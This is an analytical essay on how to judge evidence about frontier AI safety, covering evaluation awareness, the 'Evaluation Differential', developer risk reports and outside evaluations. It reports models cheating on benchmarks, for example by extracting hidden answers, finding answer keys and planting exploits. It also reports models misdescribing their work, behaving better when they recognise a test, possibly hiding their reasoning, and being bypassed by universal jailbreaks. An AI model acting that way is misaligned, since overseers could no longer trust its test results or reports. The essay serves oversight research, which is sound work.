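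Other studies have found small effects or none. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri et al. (2025), in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and Knecht et al. (2026), in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

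That last result may explain part of the disagreement. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might bypass a restriction because it looks like part of the challenge, while a model that guesses the purpose correctly might behave unusually well. If so, a test can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is, and readers can't apply one standard discount to every result.

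Newer models may also be better at recognising tests than those in the older studies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick experiment with a honeypot that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Across the whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, but it also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The results are tentative, and the added line was the one that had looked most promising in earlier work. They still suggest that any clean honeypot result, including GPT-6 Astra's record of going for none of OpenAI's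 honeypots, could come from a well-behaved model or from one that has become good at recognising honeypots.

### When a model stops mentioning the test

A model may mention being tested less often for a good reason or a bad one. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives two possible explanations from OpenAI's system card. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them without writing it down.

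OpenAI has met the same problem during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, traces how o3 came to reason about graders and monitors. While the model was learning to solve harder problems, and before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders or oversight later fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader.

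Internal measurements reduce this uncertainty but leave open how test awareness changes behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic combined tools that read the model's internals with an AI judge, and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse without that awareness, or by how much.

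Anthropic had earlier faced a similar problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The company declined to report full results because the model had often written that it recognised the scenarios, according to a passage from the system card quoted by Willison (2025). That was the right decision, since other people would have repeated a low blackmail rate without mentioning that the model had recognised the tests.

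A more constructive remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use, as OpenAI does by replaying ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, against 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional benchmark tasks. Those benchmarks included SWE-bench, but the last figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because the companies studied different models and measured different things. OpenAI tested whether a model can identify a test when asked, while Anthropic looked for signs that it had done so unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, likewise argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers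 measured.

Replayed conversations can miss severe failures, because ordinary users rarely put a model in a position to cause them. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers who want to know how a model behaves when it could blackmail someone have to invent the situation, and a model is more likely to recognise an invented situation as a test than a real one.

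### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a way to work out which claims survive this problem. They compare how often a model shows some behaviour when the same tasks come in two kinds of context, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Let P_T be the rate in test-like contexts and P_D the rate in contexts like deployment. The Evaluation Differential is the difference between them:

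ED = P_T − P_D

If a model deceives people in 5% of test-like runs and 8% of runs that resemble ordinary use, the differential for deception is −3 percentage points. Each behaviour has its own differential. The definition compares only what the model does, so it doesn't require the model to be aware of anything. The format of the prompt, for example, could change the model's behaviour instead.

An averaged score cannot reveal the differential. For example, one model might show the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes the two kinds of context equally and reports the average, both models score 50%, although the first has a differential of 100 percentage points and the second has none. More runs would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the models. A benchmark that contains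 only test-like tasks is worse, because it measures P_T and provides no information about P_D.

Their worked example concerns scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues aims its users would not accept. The numbers are invented. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below a limit of 10%. Other evidence indicates that recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so ED is −0.20. Then

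P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

The real rate is 25%, well above the 10% limit, although the test result was only 5%. The claim holds only if the test suppresses scheming by no more than 5 points, the gap between the result and the limit. A developer whose result is far below its limit can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about the model recognizing the test than one that has only just passed.

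How much a differential damages a claim depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim based on a test | What remains if behaviour differs between test and use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | Still true of the test conditions, but gives no rate for ordinary use |
| The rate in use is no higher than in the test | Stands if there is evidence that the test makes the behaviour at least as common as it is in use |
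| The rate in use is 5% | Weakens to a range, or to a limit on one side if the direction of the difference is known |
| The rate in use is below 10% | May be the reverse of the truth if the test suppresses the behaviour |
| Any claim about use, when nobody can estimate the difference | Undetermined until someone can |

The case in the first row helps anyone trying to prove that some models are unsafe. A model that writes a working attack in a test is able to write one, whether or not it recognised the test. But a differential can weaken or reverse claims about rates or limits, and claims that a model is safe in use are nearly always of this kind.

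The o3 experiment shows how much the limit matters. If the highest acceptable rate of covert actions were 20%, o3 would pass with its measured 13.2% but fail with the 24.2% it reached without the reasoning about evaluation. It would fail at both rates with a limit of 10% and pass at both with a limit of 30%. The 24.2% may not be closer to the rate in real use, because a test without evaluation awareness still differs from ordinary use in many other respects, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out.

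TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, is a proposed audit for finding the differential for a real model. The auditor first writes down the original claim word for word, with the behaviour it concerns and any limit, then builds the two sets of contexts and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. Next, the auditor collects any available signs that the model recognises a test, runs the same tasks on the same version of the model in the deployment-like contexts, and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which change the behaviour. The result is a narrower claim, printed next to the original. An outsider with only ordinary access to the model can do most of this, but reading the model's internals requires the developer's cooperation.

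It is hard to decide which contexts count as "like deployment". If the developer alone chooses them, it could pick ones in which its model behaves well, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice. Some tests have no realistic counterpart, which leaves the claim undetermined. A developer that knows which cues an audit removes could also train its model to behave well when those particular cues are missing. The published applications so far use only public reports of three earlier cases, and none of them measured a differential directly.

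The differential across a set of tasks is also an average, so it can be as misleading as the scores it is meant to correct. If a model behaves 20 points better in tests on half the tasks and 20 points worse on the other half, its overall differential is zero. Auditors should therefore report the differential by type of task, especially since Hsu and Arnesen found that its direction can depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

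### Models that cheat on the test

Recognising a test can also help a model cheat on it. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by Anthropic in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its question was oddly specific and guessed that it came from BrowseComp. The model then used the research skills that the benchmark was supposed to measure to find the answer key, and took its answer from there.

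Anthropic's improved checks flagged 11 such solutions in the version of the test where several agents work together. After the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, Opus 4.6 still got eight of them right, so the overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the flagged problems was a better correction than marking them wrong, because it showed that the model could solve most of them without cheating.

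Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into obtaining the solution and fooling the automatic scorer. In CAISI's own records up to late 2025, models cheated in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by searching the web for answers. On an internal benchmark of known software flaws, they cheated in at least 4.8% of attempts by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic or similar means instead of exploiting the flaw. The true rates could be higher, since the search for cheating may have missed cases.

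With GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating made the main result unusable. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 it reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that the final answer had to pass. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

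| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given, since this is beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so someone who quotes only the 11.3 hours is quoting a number that METR rejected, even though it came from METR's standard method.

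None of the three methods is neutral, as an invented example shows. A model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers discard those attempts. The 40% figure is right if the model cheated only on tasks it couldn't solve, and the 70% figure is right if it could have solved all of them honestly. The 57% figure is right if the tasks it cheated on were no harder than the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a highly capable model, which is why the upper end of the interval is several years of full-time work.

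Cheating may hide an ability and so make a model look safer than it is. A model that could have done a long research task honestly but took a shortcut scores zero, the same as a model that could not do the task at all. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the conclusion depends on the quality of that evidence, and the time-horizon test adds little support.

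Better test design can prevent some cheating. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the task and reading transcripts with AI tools. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts around it also affect how often models cheat, so two testers could report different rates for the same model. But the corrections work only for cheating that somebody notices. When peralice first skimmed the few runs that the grader had flagged for cheating by Fable 5.2, the flags looked like mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, stating numbers that differed from those in its code.

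METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much cheating and concealment, the monitoring would probably also have caught something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary test before release cannot settle the matter, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

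## Reading a developer's case that its model is safe

Developers usually present their evidence as a five-step argument. They define a threshold of dangerous ability, test the model against it, decide whether the model has reached it, describe the safeguards, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Only the tests of the model and its safeguards are measurements. The rest is judgement, so a reader should identify each judgement and check the developer's reasons for it.

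### How OpenAI got from test scores to "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in two areas, cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and says that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The most direct test would be to watch novices do laboratory work with the model's help. OpenAI refers to earlier studies of this kind, but for the new models it relied largely on four written tests. It chose these tests because it hypothesized that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed.

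| Test | OpenAI's line | Source of the line | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 84.1% (Terra), counting refusals as correct |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.0% (Sol) |

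Three of the four scores are above the threshold, and OpenAI treats the models as High as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests a model has to pass, so a reader can't tell whether two would have been enough. The omission matters little here because OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

The finding that the models are not "Critical", the next level up, needs more support. A model is Critical in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI used three tests of protein and DNA design, and the models scored below its threshold on all three. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package their contents. Sol scored 0.529, barely above its predecessor GPT-5.5's 0.528 and below the threshold of 0.600. But OpenAI calls that threshold preliminary and based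 it on expert guidance. It set the other two partly from a survey of 20 experts. It also warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Sol with the biological content filters off, concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A model can give experts serious help and still be "not Critical", as OpenAI found Sol to be, because the Critical threshold concerns new threats.

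In cybersecurity, it is easier to see what would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI ran Sol for days against widely used, well-defended software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. Several such exploits would have been strong evidence that Sol was Critical. OpenAI extended the finding to Terra and Luna because they did worse than Sol on simpler hacking tests, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement. In the same month, Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in doesn't strictly refute the finding, because one definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems and Sol did not act alone. But it does show that a model found not to be Critical can take part in a real intrusion.

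The last step is the hardest to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company from releasing a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed to do this. The system card doesn't give a probability of severe harm or the level at which that probability would be too high.

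AISI's results show how much the missing standard matters. In every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI still released the models, arguing that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. It also notes that AISI could see the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers, all of which real attackers lack.

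This is a fair reply, but the card doesn't include an estimate of how long the same testers would have needed with the public product. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours would be too few, so it is hard to name a test result that would have shown the safeguards to be insufficient. Two months later, OpenAI used the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The safeguards may have improved as much as the model's abilities did, but a reader can't tell from the phrase.

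OpenAI claims that all three GPT-5.6 models are safe in the sense that the public products carry an acceptable risk of severe harm. It does not claim that the models never fail, and it makes no claim about other companies' models. The card, if accepted in full, is therefore evidence that some frontier models are safe in this sense, but not that all are.

### Results before and after safeguards

The GPT-5.6 card includes tests of the model alone, the monitoring alone, and the whole product, so each figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these was tested.

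| Result | Safeguards active |
|---|---|
| Sol gives no unsafe answer to 94.3% of severe biology prompts | Trained refusals only |
| The monitoring system catches 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases | Monitoring only |
| Sol solves 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search | No blocking |
| The same jailbreak succeeds on 10.0% of the tasks | All, before further fixes |
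| The same jailbreak succeeds on 0% of the tasks | All, after further fixes |

The three jailbreak results are the most useful because they test the same attack on three configurations. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without any jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability, and the fall to 10% must be due to the safeguards. The final 0% is weaker evidence because OpenAI had studied this attack and strengthened the system against it, and AISI got past the safeguards with other attacks.

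The two biology figures are harder to combine. Suppose both came from the same prompts. Sol gives an unsafe answer to 5.7% of them, and the monitor misses 5.2% of harmful cases. If the two failures are independent, about 0.3% of the prompts produce an unsafe answer that reaches the user (0.057 × 0.052). If the monitor misses the same cases that the model gets wrong, the figure could be as high as 5.2%, about 17 times as much. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make their failures less alike, but only a test of both layers together can show how well that worked.

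Results measured only with safeguards in place don't show what happens if someone gets past the safeguards, steals the model or uses it through a product that lacks them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that changing the instructions for its chat service, claude.ai, had largely fixed the problem. That result is relevant to people using claude.ai, but a company that builds its own service on the model would have to check whether its own instructions have the same effect.

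### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports that cover several models at once. The August report is 186 pages long and describes the situation on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Its chapter on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model for internal use only.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument of that chapter. Anthropic first divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind it multiplies three quantities:

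risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic rates these quantities in words, such as "low" or "very low". It rates the probability of known misalignment as high, because it has seen examples, but argues that the harm is low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) objects that equations of this kind are true by definition and help only if someone can measure the terms. The equations do still show a reader which judgement to question.

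Most of Anthropic's other judgements depend on its judgement that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Several later claims have the form "we have not seen this, so it is unlikely", which works only if Anthropic would have seen it if it had happened. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false.

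thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The objection is a strong one. The incidents don't show that the models can hide misconduct, but they do show that Anthropic missed misconduct that nobody was hiding.

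The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but wanted to allow for more uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the change. The new evidence therefore affected the conclusion through a debate among executives rather than a rule set beforehand.

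The chapter on chemical and biological weapons describes a case in which a developer was wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous biological help did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody received a warning.

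Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges and staff read the most suspicious ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But in its February report, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms, and it has now retroactively changed that rating to "low". It also now thinks similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely. Testing the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because they were not running. A developer's case therefore has to include evidence that the safeguards are on everywhere the case assumes they are.

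Developers can also change their thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in its words "to better track the threat model of concern". The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may provide significant help but finds that they don't reach the new threshold. A finding in August that the threshold was not reached therefore means something different from the same finding in April. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but thinks they should need much better reasons, especially when a release is pending. In the system card for the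 later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model was below the revised threshold, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic has become less sure about automated research as well. In February, it wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report from that month did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When every new model gets close to full marks, the scores can't show how near a model is to a threshold, so the developer has to rely on its staff's impressions.

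### Different risks under the same word

Developers also choose which risks to assess. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a single, older model under a framework with four main areas of risk. Only two of the four have a rating in both of the other documents:

| Risk | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
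| Biological and chemical weapons | High capability | Low risk | Covered, with radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | High capability | No rating | Covered |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Below High capability | Low risk | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Not a threat model | Covered |
| Misalignment | Tests, but no capability rating | Low risk | Exploratory approach |

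In this table, OpenAI's "High" describes what a model could do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so both ratings could apply to the same model.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, points out that Anthropic gave cyberattacks no chapter or rating, even though they account for more of the report's changes than anything else. Anthropic does test hacking in its system cards, but the statement "Anthropic rates its catastrophic risks as low" would still be misleading without a list of the risks it rated.

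Google DeepMind (2025) separates the threshold from the final judgement more clearly. It defines "critical capability levels", applies some protections before a model reaches them, and promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Reaching a level should therefore change the finding about capability, but not necessarily the finding that the risk is acceptable. For the second finding, a reader has to look for the reasons Google DeepMind gives for accepting the risk, as with "sufficiently minimize".

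### Safety cases and the attempt to put a number on them

A safety case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Writing an argument this way can expose missing reasons. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use an example whose main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it, that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims support these, until each rests on evidence. If a developer has tested only conventional attacks, readers can easily see that the claim about new kinds of attack lacks evidence.

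This example is an "inability" argument, in which the developer claims that the system is safe because it can't do the harm. In a "control" argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that safeguards prevent it. In a "trustworthiness" argument, the developer claims that the system could do harm but won't. OpenAI's case for GPT-5.6 is an inability argument at the Critical level and mainly a control argument at the High level. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could no longer make the inability argument for cybersecurity at the Critical level, so it had to rely much more on the safeguards.

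Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to assess how confident a reader should be in a developer's safety case. The method involves checking the logic, searching for "defeaters" (reasons the argument might fail) and, where possible, giving a probability that the argument supports its main claim. This probability is separate from any probability in the claim itself. For example, a developer might claim that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1%, and be 90% confident in the argument for that claim.

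They applied the method to a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and each has probability p, the whole fragment has probability p^7. To reach 95% confidence overall, each component needs

p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. A simpler method adds up the doubts. Seven components may share a total doubt of 5%, so each can have about 0.7%, which again gives 99.3%. That sum is cautious, since the true confidence can't be lower even if the components depend on one another. If each component had 95% confidence, which sounds high, the product would be only about 70%.

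Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify 99.3% confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They add that an argument could do better if several different lines of evidence supported the same claim. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. But several of Anthropic's claims about misalignment depend on its ability to notice misconduct, so a failure there would weaken all of them.

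Small disagreements between experts also have large effects. An assessor who gives each of the seven components 99% gets about 93% overall, while one who gives each 90% gets about 48%. Another team might not be able to reproduce either figure, because experts often don't write down all their reasons.

Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Their version replaces the experts with AI language models, so others can repeat the procedure and read all the reasoning. This would make the estimates more reproducible but not necessarily more accurate, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The estimates may be less useful than the accompanying search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case could be wrong. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join that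 search because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### What outsiders can't check

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that frontier AI has an "evidential inversion". In most machine-learning research, the norm is that more consequential claims need more disclosure, but they find that in AI safety such claims often come with less. Researchers can rerun a standard image-recognition test with public code and data. But a red team's finding about weapons may come with only a paragraph of prose, and a developer's overall conclusion about risk may come with no traceable method.

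The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about their models. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without knowing the overlap, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a test question or reproduced an answer from its training data.

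The index measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and an industry average doesn't show how good any one document is. The inversion also seems overstated for the best recent documents. OpenAI names its biology tests, explains where most of the thresholds came from and gives scores that would have counted against it. The gap in the GPT-5.6 card is between those results and the judgement behind "sufficiently minimize". That still supports the main point of Vishwarupe and colleagues, because this judgement justified the release and is the part outsiders are least able to check.

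*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It also criticises the presentation of a result from AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The researchers found this result "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The headline may still be true, since a sevenfold increase can leave a low rate, but someone who read only the headline wouldn't learn that the model had become worse in this respect.

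The criticism is weaker for self-harm, where the researchers also found a decline, because Anthropic mentions those regressions near the beginning of the card. Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and test material in its training data. The number of criticisms, like the number of incidents, is therefore a poor way to rank developers.

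Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that these frameworks vary substantially in scope. Rating a framework can show how good a company's promises are, but not whether the company kept them. For example, Anthropic's framework could have earned full marks for its biological classifiers during the eleven months when they weren't running on the contractors' platforms.

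Developers reply that some details are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI withholds parts of its safeguards report because they could help attackers. It has shared its four scenarios for new biological threats with selected outside experts, but not with the public. The danger is a good reason to keep prompts, attack methods and weapons scenarios secret, but not to withhold the number of trials, the rule for combining several test results or the level of risk the company will accept, which would be of little use to someone making a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allows redactions to protect training methods and the identities of organisations it works with. These secrets may be legitimate, but they are partly commercial. Anthropic removed an entire incident from the August report. In a review that the company commissioned and published, Claude Mythos 5 rated that incident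 among the most informative about the model's alignment. According to The Next Web, Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

They also reply that nobody knows a model as well as the company that built it. Developers can read internal logs, test versions without safeguards and follow a model through training, and outsiders would probably never have found the gap on the contractors' platforms. But Anthropic didn't know about it either when it published the February rating. Inside knowledge is a good reason to read a developer's evidence closely, but a weaker reason to accept a conclusion whose evidence is missing. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest confidential review to check such evidence without publishing it.

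## Judging an independent evaluation

An independent evaluation can mean a few days with a chatbot or several months inside the company that built it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers had run 68% themselves. A small group of outside organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, and the same ones appear across different developers. How much weight an outside result deserves depends on the conditions the evaluator worked under, and a good report states them.

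### Who chose the tests

An evaluator can repeat the developer's tests or run new ones. A repeat can catch mistakes and selective reporting, but it will miss whatever the developer did not test. If a company tests whether its model helps people make dangerous viruses but not dangerous bacteria, an outsider who reruns the same questions can confirm the score without learning whether the model helps with bacteria.

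Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose member firms develop frontier models, treats outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, useful "in appropriate contexts" for confirming safety claims and adding expertise. Evaluators can, for instance, help confirm that a developer's own methods measure the relevant abilities. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria, not just validate those a company has picked. Both positions suit the people who hold them, since the Forum's members are the companies under test, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for Apollo Research, METR and the nonprofit lab Transluce, which could expect to do some of the auditing. But a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe should side with Brundage and look for at least some tests that the developer did not choose.

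In an early example of testing by competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. On OpenAI's tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. A rival has the skills to test a frontier model and little reason to overstate its safety. But it also has a commercial interest in finding faults, or possibly in going easy on a company that is testing its own models in return. Both companies have long since replaced the models they tested, so the results are now of historical interest. Few outsiders at the time could have run comparable private tests.

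The tests have to match the claim, whoever picks them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim that an outside test might support, each needing a different setup: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that one model does better than another. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible "harness", OpenAI's word for a model's scaffolding. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker the claim is supposed to cover. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even if this understates what one of them can do.

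The token budget can affect a score as much as the harness does. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI rightly concludes that such a score is a lower bound. It also warns that a safeguard test could exaggerate the danger if it uses far more resources than any real attacker has.

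OpenAI wants reports to explain how the evaluators checked for problems such as refusals, deliberate underperformance, leaked answers and cheating. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting the tests.

This is sound advice, and a report that followed it would be much easier to judge than most. But the advice gives OpenAI some influence over how its models are tested. OpenAI tells evaluators how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable, because many customers will use the model that way, but an evaluator should also try approaches that OpenAI did not suggest. The playbook leaves open how to test for misalignment, and it doesn't cover who pays the evaluators or who controls what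 they publish.

### What the evaluator could see

An evaluator with access only to the product on sale can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or whether a filter stopped it. Limits on the number of requests can also keep the sample too small. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts deeper access into three groups. With "black-box" access, evaluators send requests before release and read the outputs. With "grey-box" access, they also get some internal data, and with "white-box" access, they can see all of the model's internal activity and train it further.

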